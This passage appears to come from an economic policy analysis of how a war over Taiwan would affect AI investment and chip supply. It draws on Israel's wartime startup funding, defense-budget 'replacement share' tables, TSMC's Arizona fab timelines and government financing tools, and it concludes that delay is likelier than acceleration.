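Israel is a recent test case for whether war deters technology investors. Its startups raised $10 billion in 2023, the year the war in Gaza began, $12.2 billion in 2024 and $15.6 billion in 2025 (Scheer, 2025). The 2025 total was slightly higher than in 2022 but far below the $27 billion raised in 2021 (CTech, 2025).

Most of the decline came before the war began in October 2023. Funding had fallen by more than 40 percent in 2022. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, reports in *47% of R&D in Israel in 2023 Was Funded by Foreign Investors* that foreign investment fell by 53 percent in 2023 and Israeli investment by 62 percent, a steeper drop than in Scheer's figures. But the agency notes that technology companies in other countries also raised less in 2023 and 2024.

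Fighting with Iran had little visible effect on the totals. Funding fell from $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.8 billion in the third, which the agency associates with Israel's operation against Iran. Without one company's $2 billion deal in the second quarter, the decline was from $3 billion to $2.8 billion. In the first half of 2026, when a larger war with Iran began, private technology companies raised $7.6 billion, 52 percent more than a year earlier, according to Globes' *Israeli tech fundraising up 52% in H1 2026* (2026).

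Some damage does not show in the totals. Investors made only 97 deals in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 140 a quarter in 2019 and 2020, and young companies raised less than before. The Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026) reports that annual growth in the industry's output slowed from an average of 6.5 percent in 2008–2022 to 1.9 percent in 2023–2025. That left output about 5 percent below its earlier trend. The number of technology workers leaving the country for long periods rose by more than 40 percent.

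Israel's experience is fairly good evidence that investors will keep funding promising technology in a country at war. It is weaker evidence about a war over Taiwan, because foreigners provide 70 percent of Israel's venture capital, their own economies were not in crisis, and Israeli companies could still buy chips. The $15.6 billion invested was also small, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in eight days.

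### The replacement share

The replacement share is the part of a wartime budget increase that would have to go to AI to make up the lost private investment:

**Replacement share = (yearly AI capex × fraction lost) ÷ added defense budget**

Wall Street analysts expect the five largest American hyperscalers to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. If a war eliminated half of that, the gap would be $550 billion a year.

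The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would add about $440 billion to the Pentagon's budget. Even if all of it went to AI, it would not fully replace the lost private investment. An increase on the scale of the Korean War's, $2.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion, could replace that investment with 19 to 23 percent of the new money. An increase on the scale of World War II's, $12 trillion, could replace it with less than 5 percent.

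The table varies the fraction of private AI investment lost. It also includes a $1.25 trillion increase, the middle of the safer range for a long war over Taiwan.

| Capex lost | Added $0.44 trillion | Added $1.25 trillion | Added $2.4 trillion | Added $2.9 trillion | Added $12 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter ($275 billion) | 63% | 22% | 11% | 9% | 2% |
| Half ($550 billion) | 125% | 44% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
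| Three-quarters ($825 billion) | 188% | 66% | 34% | 28% | 7% |
| All ($1.1 trillion) | 250% | 88% | 46% | 38% | 9% |

A single $300 billion supplemental for a short war could not replace half of private AI capital spending. Replacing even a quarter would take 92 percent of the money, and the military would need most of the supplemental to replace lost ships, aircraft and missiles.

The percentages are also too low for the start of a long war, because the Pentagon pays out new money slowly. If outlays followed the Korean War pattern and rose by $760 billion in the first year, filling a $550 billion gap would take 72 percent of the increase.

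The government might instead want to protect only frontier AI. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so replacing half of their investment would probably cost less than the $275 billion a year in the table's first row.

#### How much AI would probably get

If AI received the same 1 percent share that advanced research did in World War II, a $2.9 trillion increase would provide $29 billion for AI, only about 5 percent of a $550 billion loss in private investment. Even 1 percent of $12 trillion would replace about 22 percent of that loss.

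AI might do better than that today. AI computing makes up about a tenth of the increase the Pentagon requested for 2027. A tenth of a $2.9 trillion increase would be $290 billion, or 53 percent of the gap, while a tenth of the more likely $1.25 trillion increase would replace only 23 percent. But Congress has shown little interest in funding the AI computing in the Pentagon's request.

Replacing all the lost private investment would also take money from weapons. If procurement and research received 57 percent of a $2.9 trillion increase, the same share as in 1951, AI would need a third of that amount. A government that had just lost dozens of ships would be unlikely to agree unless it thought AI could decide the war.

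### Chip production outside Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, range from 62 to 92 percent. Bloomberg's 62 percent is Taiwan's share of production capacity in 2024. Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, puts Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 90 percent, and Vision of Humanity gives an older figure of 92 percent.

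The lower figure is newer and probably counts more of the chips that Intel and Samsung make. The higher figures are a better guide for frontier AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan produces virtually all of the advanced chips that developers need to train and run the leading models.

#### Arizona

TSMC's factories in Phoenix are the main American alternative, and the company says it plans to invest $265 billion there. The table shows their progress, based on *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A fab is a chip factory, and a smaller number of nanometers (nm) means a newer manufacturing process.

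| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, a still newer process | Equipment due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | Not given | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Not given | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, no production date |
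| First packaging plant | – | Early construction began in 2026 |

Output from TSMC's Arizona site is still small. The site earned more than NT$40 billion (new Taiwan dollars) in the second quarter of 2026, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026), or a little over 3 percent of TSMC's revenue of about NT$1.2 trillion. If AI chips bring in roughly half of TSMC's revenue, using the entire Arizona site to make them would replace only about 7 percent of the company's AI production.

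Even that would require packaging, in which another plant joins several processors and memory chips into one working unit. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so some AI chips made in Arizona still have to travel there and back before anyone can use them. A blockade could leave American companies with finished processors they could not turn into AI servers.

The other advanced chipmakers have limits too. Intel supplies more than 70 percent of PC processors, and Samsung makes about a third of the processors in its own phones, according to Bloomberg. Both could make more chips for AI, but only TSMC produces them at the scale and precision that frontier models require, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write. South Korea, where Samsung is based, also makes much of the memory used in AI chips. Bloomberg expects a war to reduce the country's GDP by 23 percent, partly by disrupting shipping.

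#### How long replacement would take

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production could fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

TSMC's second Arizona fab suggests that 20 months is too short. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and production would begin in 2026. The company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). On that schedule, volume production would begin almost five years after construction started, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan.

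A wartime government could speed up some of the work by waiving permits and paying for night shifts, as it did in the 1940s. But the last stage, qualifying the production lines, is hard to rush. It can take up to a year after workers install the equipment, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

About five years seems a reasonable estimate for replacing a large part of the lost Taiwanese chip supply. Fifteen years is probably too pessimistic, since TSMC is already building several plants in the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the country is unlikely to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A full replacement would take longer, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, doubts that American fabs will replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future.

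### What extra money could buy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories outside Taiwan can make one million AI chips a year, and companies buy them all for $40,000 each. The government then spends another $40 billion on chips. The factories cannot make more chips, so buyers bid up the price until each chip costs about $80,000. Total spending doubles from $40 billion to $80 billion, but the country still gets one million chips.

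Most of the government's money would have gone to chipmakers and their suppliers as higher profits, even though the spending would appear to have replaced $40 billion of lost investment. Higher prices would still draw chips away from less valuable uses and give manufacturers a reason to expand, but the new plants would open years later.

New fabs would still be worth paying for, and they are cheap relative to a war budget. TSMC expected to invest at most $64 billion worldwide in 2026, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Its $265 billion Arizona plan would cost 9 percent of one year's increase in defense spending on the Korean War scale. The government could also build power plants and data centers to be ready when chip deliveries recovered.

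Research would be another good use of the money, because better methods can get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. But a large hiring program would mostly raise salaries at first, as Goolsbee found for earlier defense research.

Renting existing chips would have the quickest effect. At a prewar price of about $15,000 a year for one H100, the state could use the $29 billion from a 1 percent share to rent 1.9 million of them for a year. They would provide slightly more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

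Wartime prices would probably be much higher. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of a second data center. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100, and at that price $29 billion would rent about 580,000 for a year. Either way, the government would take the chips from other users without adding to the country's supply.

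### Loans, guarantees and other cheaper tools

The replacement share is calculated as if the government paid the full cost of the investment it replaces. The government could often keep private investment going for much less.

#### Loans and guarantees

When the government guarantees loans, the budget has to cover only the expected losses. If officials expected to lose 10 percent, guaranteeing $550 billion in data center loans would cost $55 billion. That is 2 percent of a $2.9 trillion increase and 13 percent of the $440 billion request, which was too small to replace the investment directly.

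The Pentagon's existing $200 billion lending authority could help a great deal in a financial panic, when sound companies cannot borrow. But in a chip shortage, new data centers might stand empty and borrowers might default. If expected losses rose to 50 percent, the same guarantees would cost $275 billion.

In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. A war would put both promises in doubt. Bloomberg assumes that it would shrink Taiwan's economy by 40 percent.

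#### Equity stakes

The government can also buy shares, which gives a company cash it never has to repay. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel through chip programs. Supporting a hyperscaler would cost far more, as Alphabet's share sale in June 2026 was almost ten times the size of the Intel deal.

Israel's Startup Fund, launched in 2024, invests alongside private investors in funding rounds. This lets the same amount of public money support more investment, but it works only while some private investors are still willing to take part.

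#### Purchase contracts

A promise to buy can cost the government little, as with machine tools in World War II. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the rare earth producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. The government pays only when the market price falls below the minimum.

Officials could guarantee data center owners a similar minimum rent for their computing power. If AI companies kept renting it, the guarantee might cost the government nothing. The guarantee would also give lenders a reason to keep financing construction, provided the owners could get chips.

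#### Tax write-offs

The government has few tax incentives left to offer, since companies can already deduct the cost of most new equipment immediately. A 2025 law also raised the tax credit for building American chip factories to 35 percent. Congress could raise it again, but that would not make a factory open much sooner.

#### Defense Production Act orders

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act cost little and, unlike the other tools, directly address a shortage. TSMC's Arizona site is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. Officials could shift some of that capacity to AI processors, although each new chip design would first have to pass tests on the production line.

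They could also claim time on American cloud companies' servers. But the law cannot compel factories in Taiwan or South Korea to produce anything.

### The best case for acceleration

War would be most likely to speed up AI if the fighting were short and Taiwan's factories survived. Chip shipments would resume within months, while a frightened Congress approved years of higher defense spending. Private investment would recover, and the government would add to it. If a tenth of a Korean War-scale increase in defense spending went to AI, that $290 billion a year would raise the expected $1.1 trillion of capital spending by about a quarter.

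Pooling the chips that companies already own could help one project much more, and officials could also give that project electricity, staff and permission to build quickly.

Replacing lost private AI investment with state money would require American leaders to decide early in the war that AI was worth more than other weapons. Otherwise, most of the new defense spending would go to ships and missiles.

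### The best case for delay

The case for delay requires only that Taiwan's factories stop for a long time, which could happen even if nobody targeted them. Bloomberg notes that many military targets are close to economic centers, that cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and that engineers might refuse to work during a siege. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one side would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry in a shooting war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China might see slowing American AI as one benefit of an attack.

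Pooling half of the world's chips would make up for only about one year of growth in OpenAI's computing power, which has been about fourfold a year. After two years without new chip deliveries, the pooled project would have a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI would have had if its growth had continued, and after three years it would have a sixteenth.

Better algorithms would make up some of the difference, and chipmakers outside Taiwan would supply some new hardware. But the two countries could sabotage each other's data centers and power grids.

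The case that war would delay AI development is stronger than the case that it would accelerate it. Almost any American war with China over Taiwan would interrupt chip shipments, while acceleration depends on the chip factories surviving and the government choosing AI over more familiar weapons.
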